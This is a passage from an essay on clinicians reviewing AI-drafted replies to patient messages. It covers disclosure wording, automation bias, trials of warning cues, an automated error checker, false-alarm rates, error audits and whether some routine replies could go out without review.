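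The wording of the disclosure can reduce this risk. "AI may make mistakes, so please verify important information" gives the patient the reviewer's job of checking the reply. If Dr. T. did review the reply, the disclosure could instead read, "Software helped draft this reply, and Dr. T. reviewed it and is responsible for it." The patient would still know that AI was used, but the checking would remain Dr. T.'s job. Adding a way to reach the office, as California already requires for unreviewed messages, would let her raise a concern without making her responsible for finding errors.

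## Whether review can be made reliable

Telling a patient that Dr. T. reviewed a reply is reassuring only if his review would have caught a mistake. In *The limits of clinician vigilance as an AI safety bulwark*, Adler-Milstein, Redelmeier and Wachter (2024) argued against relying heavily on clinicians to keep medical AI safe, because human watchfulness is unreliable. The simulations of missed errors published since then fit their argument.

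*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon, 2026) makes a similar case with a thyroid scan. A physician thinks a nodule is harmless, but an AI tool flags it as highly suspicious. Accepting the flag could lead to unnecessary care. Overriding it takes time and paperwork, and exposes the physician to liability if the tool is right. Disagreeing with a drafted reply is easier, since a physician can usually delete a line without explaining why. But the physician still has to notice the error, often at the end of a full day of appointments.

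Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan, has a broader objection. He examined 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws (Green, 2021). People are mostly unable to do the checking the policies expect, and the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable by promising that somebody will catch the errors. Vendors and agencies can then avoid accountability for the harm. Green later added that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule (Ford School, *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight*, 2025), as do physicians clearing their inboxes.

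A hospital could make the same mistake with drafts. Suppose reviewers catch a third of errors, roughly as in Biro's simulation. If 9% of a tool's drafts contain errors, about 6% will still contain errors after review, the same rate as a tool that makes errors in 6% of its drafts and gets no review. Managers who would never let the second tool write to patients might still buy the first because they assume reviewers catch nearly everything.

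These are good arguments against assuming that review works, but they don't show that it can't be improved. The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) describes the legal scholar Price's proposal to give clinicians clear, limited oversight roles, backed by training and monitoring, so that hospitals don't set them up to fail. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* reports that automation bias is worse where an interface encourages people to accept its output by default, and notes that this is a design choice. Green's alternative also allows for human review. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using it, show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, and win public approval. A hospital that followed the evidence rule would measure how often its reviewers miss errors before relying on them.

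### A trial of warnings

One way to improve review is to warn physicians when advice may be wrong. Qazi and colleagues tested this in a randomized trial, posted as a preprint in June 2026, after earlier finding that AI-trained physicians follow bad advice. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians judged six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

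The control group saw the recommendations alone. According to the trial's registry record, the other group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical datasets and a traffic light for each recommendation. Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) each gave a confidence rating, and the average set the light's color. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was at least that high but under 100%, and green at 100%. For example, if ChatGPT's usual accuracy were 80%, ratings of 60%, 70% and 85% would average about 72%, and the light would be red.

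Physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher for diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). According to a copy of the registry record on Syfrah (2026), the most accurate top diagnosis earns 18 points, while most other items earn at most one. If a physician loses 60% of a case's points for a wrong top diagnosis, one more correct diagnosis in six cases would raise that physician's average by 10 points. A gain of 7.6 points would then mean about three extra correct diagnoses for every four physicians. That would be a useful improvement, but the confidence interval also includes a very small one.

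The abstract gives only the difference across all six cases, although the warnings could have helped physicians on the faulty cases and hurt them on the sound ones. A gain of 7.6 points could mean that physicians scored 15.2 points higher on the three faulty cases and the same on the others. It could also mean that they gained 20 points on the faulty cases and lost 4.8 on the sound ones because the warnings discouraged them from following good advice. Most drafts in a real inbox probably have no serious errors, so the second pattern could do more harm than good there.

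The planted errors may also have been easier for the rating models to spot than a model's natural mistakes. GPT-5.1 helped rate recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and a model that misjudges a case when writing a recommendation may make the same mistake when rating it. With a draft like the amlodipine one, three models that never received the heart clinic's letter could all be confident in a reply that ignored the diuretic.

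Both groups in the trial had AI advice, so the trial can't show whether physicians who use AI with warnings do better than physicians who work without AI. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) made that comparison in a simpler task. Participants classified images of invented tissue samples, and some had help from a fictitious AI that made systematic errors. In the third of three experiments, a warning gave some protection, but warned participants with AI help still made more errors than those who worked alone.

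Vicente and Matute's first experiment suggests that wording matters. Participants followed wrong suggestions less often when told that the AI was wrong 20% of the time than when told that it was right 80% of the time. Earlier studies by Kim and Song, which Vicente and Matute cite, found no difference between the two descriptions. Still, if a health system puts a warning beside its drafts, there is no downside to stating the error rate instead of the accuracy.

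Warnings can also lose their effect in everyday use. *Provider comments reveal barriers to EHR nudge effectiveness* describes six prompts in the medical record that encouraged clinicians to follow a guideline on treating older adults with diabetes. In a pilot at two clinics, adherence rose by about 5 points, but the larger randomized trial found no effect. The physicians in Qazi's study saw the traffic light only six times, in one supervised session, while a clinician answering messages might see it thousands of times a year.

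### Automated error checking

Chen and colleagues designed their Stanford checker, Retrieval-Augmented Error Checking, to give reviewers a more specific warning by identifying what is wrong with a draft.

Physicians and researchers first wrote a list of 37 codes for possible errors. OpenAI's o3-mini model then applied the list to 1,000 messages and proposed new codes where none fitted. A physician reviewed and reorganized the result into 59 codes in five domains: clinical reasoning, communication quality and readability, privacy and security, bias and stigmatization, and accessibility. The code "missed escalation of care", for instance, means that a draft failed to direct the patient to more urgent help.

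The checker then looks for similar messages that clinicians have already answered. Software converts each message into a list of 768 numbers that represents its meaning. It compares two messages by treating their lists as arrows and calculating the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when the arrows point in the same direction and lower when they diverge. The software searches messages to the same physician, department and specialty, and retrieves the five closest, along with the clinicians' replies. A physician who reviewed the results for 56 messages found useful examples for about 86% of them.

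Finally, a language model receives the patient's message, the draft, the chart data available when the tool wrote the draft, and the five past exchanges. It first decides whether the draft contains any error and explains why. If it finds one, a second step assigns codes from the list, each with a confidence score and a justification.

Chen and colleagues compared this version with one that had no past exchanges, using a physician's labels on 100 drafts as the standard.

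| Measure | Without past exchanges | With past exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts flagged (the physician found errors in 57) | 43 | 36 |
| Drafts where all codes matched the physician's | 33% | 50% |
| Share of the physician's error codes that the checker found | 29% | 58% |
| Share of the checker's codes that the physician agreed with | 23% | 44% |

The past exchanges helped, but more than half of the codes the better checker assigned still didn't match the physician's. It flagged only 36 drafts, so at least 21 of the 57 faulty drafts passed without a warning. It reported communication problems in 32 drafts, twice as many as the physician did, but clinical reasoning problems in only 36, compared with the physician's 54. Part of that gap comes from breaches of the clinic's own procedures, which staff often know but never write down.

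Past replies are an imperfect guide to good ones. If a clinic's physicians rarely ask dizzy patients about falls, the retrieved examples won't indicate that a draft should. The checker also uses the same chart data as the drafting tool, so it too would lack the heart clinic's letter. It might flag that the draft about amlodipine asks no questions, which would at least give the physician a reason to reconsider it.

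Rule-based checkers can also miss errors. In a small test described in *Deployment protocol and base model jointly determine residual risk*, experts reviewed 30 outputs that an automated check had allowed and found clinical reasoning errors in five.

Chen and colleagues tested their checker on stored messages, so they measured whether it finds errors, not whether its flags help reviewers correct them. A health record vendor could build such a checker into the message screen, and a large health system like Stanford can develop its own. An individual physician or a small practice can do neither, which is a reason not to blame them for working without one.

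### What false alarms cost

Suppose clinicians plan to use 1,000 drafts, of which 5% contain an error. A checker flags 80% of the faulty drafts and 10% of the sound ones. It flags 40 of the 50 faulty drafts, but also 95 of the 950 sound ones. Only 40 of the 135 flagged drafts, or about 30%, contain an error.

This happens because sound drafts are so much more common than faulty ones. If *p* is the share of drafts with an error, *s* the share of those that the checker flags, and *f* the share of sound drafts that it flags by mistake, the share of flags that are right is

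*p·s* / (*p·s* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

The table applies the formula to three error rates, with *s* at 80% and *f* at 10%.

| Drafts with an error | Correct flags per 1,000 drafts | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Errors without a flag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 99 | 7% | 2 |
| 5% | 40 | 95 | 30% | 10 |
| 20% | 160 | 80 | 67% | 40 |

As drafts improve, most of the warnings from an unchanged checker will be false alarms. *Deciding with the machine* describes a nurse who receives her third sepsis alert of the night for patients she considers stable. After weeks of false positives, she dismisses the alerts by reflex. A physician who has seen two false alarms for every real one might do the same with the checker's warnings.

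Even so, the checker could save a lot of work. At two minutes per draft, checking all 1,000 against the chart would take about 33 hours, while checking only the 135 flagged drafts would take four and a half hours. The flagged drafts include four-fifths of the errors.

But reviewers may then check the other 865 drafts less carefully, and ten of those are wrong. Radiologists seem to do this. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that readers' median sensitivity, the share of cancers they found, was 71% without a misleading prompt and 39% when the AI had missed the cancer. The researchers' abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), recommends setting the AI's threshold with this risk in mind. A lower threshold would miss fewer errors but raise more false alarms.

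Whether the checker helps overall depends on how reviewers respond to it. Without it, reviewers who catch a third of errors would correct about 17 of the 50. Suppose the checker makes them less careful with unflagged drafts, so they correct only two of the ten errors there. They would then need to correct 15 of the 40 flagged errors to do as well as before. Reviewers who take the flags seriously should manage that easily, but those who dismiss most of them might not.

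### Better drafts and more time to check them

Shorter drafts would give reviewers fewer statements to check. A health system can request them in the prompt if the vendor lets it make edits. The evidence for this approach is indirect. Clinicians complain about long drafts, and those at NYU used more drafts after the team refined the prompts, but none of the studies described here tested whether shorter drafts lower the miss rate. The draft about amlodipine was already short, and its problem was what it left out. Asking only for fewer words could also cut instructions about when to seek urgent care, so the prompt should specify which instructions to keep.

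The evidence for giving the model more of the chart is better. In the Mayo Clinic comparison, drafts from systems that searched the record scored far higher than Epic's, although the models and prompts also differed. The record vendor builds the connection to the chart, and the health system can test which documents reach the model. If either knows that scanned letters don't reach the model and does nothing, it has a weak case for blaming the physician who relied on the draft.

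The vendor could also list the records that the model received, with their dates. This would be safer than adding citations to the draft's claims, because a list can show that a record is missing, while citations mainly make the draft more convincing. In one experiment, citations made physicians more likely to follow wrong advice. HealthManagement's *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* reports that the form of an explanation matters too, with radiologists performing best when a model showed its reasoning step by step and being more likely to follow wrong advice when it listed several possible diagnoses. None of these studies tested a list of records beside a drafted reply, but it would be easy to try.

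The software could also hide the draft until the clinician has formed a view. Xu, a researcher quoted by Columbia DBMI, concludes that physicians' ability to catch AI errors depends on whether they think for themselves first. For a message about a symptom, the software could prompt the physician to note what the reply must cover before it shows the draft. The physician might type "falls? other drugs?" and then see that the draft mentions neither. This would take a few seconds per message. Only the vendor can change the screen.

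A health system could also turn drafting off for high-risk messages. This follows the principle in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, which recommends matching the amount of human oversight to the potential harm. The Boston study indirectly supports withholding these drafts, since most of the dangerous drafts in it were wrong about how urgent a symptom was. Clinicians would probably lose little time, because drafts for complex messages need the most editing.

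Deciding which messages are high-risk is difficult. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages are urgent and the sorting software flags 45. The other five get drafts, and reviewers may read them less carefully because they think the software has removed the dangerous ones. A simple rule, such as not drafting replies to messages that mention a new symptom, would miss fewer urgent messages but also block drafts for many harmless ones. Managers choose the rule, so they should be responsible for its foreseeable gaps.

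Of the possible measures, protected time most clearly depends on the health system, because physicians can't add an hour to their own schedules. *Evaluating Fiscal Credibility Through the Lens of Durability* argues that clinicians have a "finite verification budget", a limit on how much AI text they can check before the tool loses their trust. But extra time may not be enough. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had more than 12 minutes per case and still followed bad advice, and time pressure did not make pathologists more likely to abandon a correct judgment.

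Protected time also weakens the business case for drafting, because a proper check probably takes more time than the tool saved in any of the live studies. A health system that pays for proper checking would need to justify the tool by better replies or less tiring work.

### Measuring whether reviewers catch errors

Health systems can't rely on reviewers' own impressions of how well they review. In a study by Ong and colleagues, described in *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support*, clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a chatbot. Their confidence rose with the chatbot, even when they changed a correct answer to a wrong one. Time on screen is not a good measure either. *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning in generative AI-enabled healthcare* warns that reviewers can take a long time and still approve a draft without scrutinizing it, and that effective reviews can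 be quick.

Planting errors in drafts would directly measure how often clinicians miss them. Airports similarly test luggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into scans. A drafting tool could occasionally show a draft with a deliberate mistake, such as the wrong drug name. If the clinician pressed send without correcting it, the software would block the message and reveal the test. Regular tests might also keep reviewers alert, because they would see errors more often.

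The tests would work better for departments than for individuals. If a department's reviewers missed 100 of 300 planted errors, the true miss rate would probably lie between 28% and 39%. If one physician missed 3 of 10, it could be from about 7% to 65%, which is too uncertain a basis for discipline. Planted errors also take clinicians' time, and a software fault could send one to a real patient. The vendor would have to build the feature and make it safe, and the health system would have to run it. Biro's simulation shows that the method can expose missed errors, but none of the live studies described here used it.

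Audits of sent replies carry less risk, because they leave the clinician's work unchanged. A physician would read a sample of replies alongside the charts and record any remaining errors. The health system already holds the messages, and *Reclaiming human clinical reasoning* recommends that it also log the AI's output, the model version and the clinician's changes. The paper cautions that heavy monitoring can invade clinicians' privacy and encourage defensive practice. Stanford Medicine (2025) describes a report from a JAMA summit that recommends monitoring similar to the tracking of drugs after approval.

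A small random audit will often miss rare errors. If one sent reply in 200 contains a serious mistake, a sample of 100 has about a 60% chance of containing none. Auditors could find more errors by concentrating on replies to messages about new symptoms and replies that the checker flagged, but they would also need a random sample to estimate the overall error rate. Auditing 100 replies a month at two minutes each would take just over three hours, so a large health system should have the staff time to do it.

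### Replies sent without review

If reviewers miss many errors and careful checking takes longer than writing the replies, a health system might consider sending some routine ones automatically. The August 2026 JAMA essay described by Medical Economics gives this some support, but only where AI alone consistently outperforms humans.

John Whyte of the AMA replied that medicine is more than a collection of tasks and also needs human judgment and intuition, according to EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions*. His reply is convincing for a message about a frightening scan, but much less so for a question about parking. The essay's argument also depends on the drafting tool consistently making fewer serious errors than the clinicians who would otherwise reply, which none of the studies described here has shown.

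Price's long-term proposal is to test AI systems as independent tools that can work without constant oversight. For portal messages, that would mean measuring errors in the model's unedited replies. An average score would not be enough because, as *Generative AI and Large Language Models in Rehabilitation* points out, a model can score well overall and still occasionally leave out a warning sign. The paper recommends testing the worst cases, checking whether the model escalates when it should, and running the same input repeatedly to see whether the answer changes.

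Showing that serious errors are rare requires checking many replies. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* replies is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit for *p* of about 3/*n*. A health system would therefore need about 3,000 replies without a serious error to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 1,000, and 30,000 for a rate below 1 in 10,000. It could collect these replies safely by having the model draft answers that nobody sends, while staff answer the same messages without seeing the drafts. Auditors would then compare the two sets and could also measure how often staff make mistakes on their own.

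A trial of unreviewed replies would have to test how the software sorts messages as well as how it writes replies. A patient might write, "Please refill my amlodipine. I have two tablets left, and I keep getting dizzy when I stand up." The software could classify this as a refill request and send an automatic reply that correctly confirms the refill without mentioning the dizziness. A medical assistant might have passed the message to a nurse. The trial should therefore include many routine requests that also mention a symptom, and should send a message to a person whenever its classification is uncertain.

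Questions about appointment times and directions are the best ones to start answering without review, because many patients already prefer a fast AI answer and mistakes are usually easy to correct. Refill requests are riskier than they look, since they can involve a change in the patient's condition. If an unreviewed reply caused harm, the health system couldn't point to a clinician's approval. It should bear primary responsibility because it would have chosen which messages to answer automatically, and the developers should be responsible for faults in the sorting or writing software they built.
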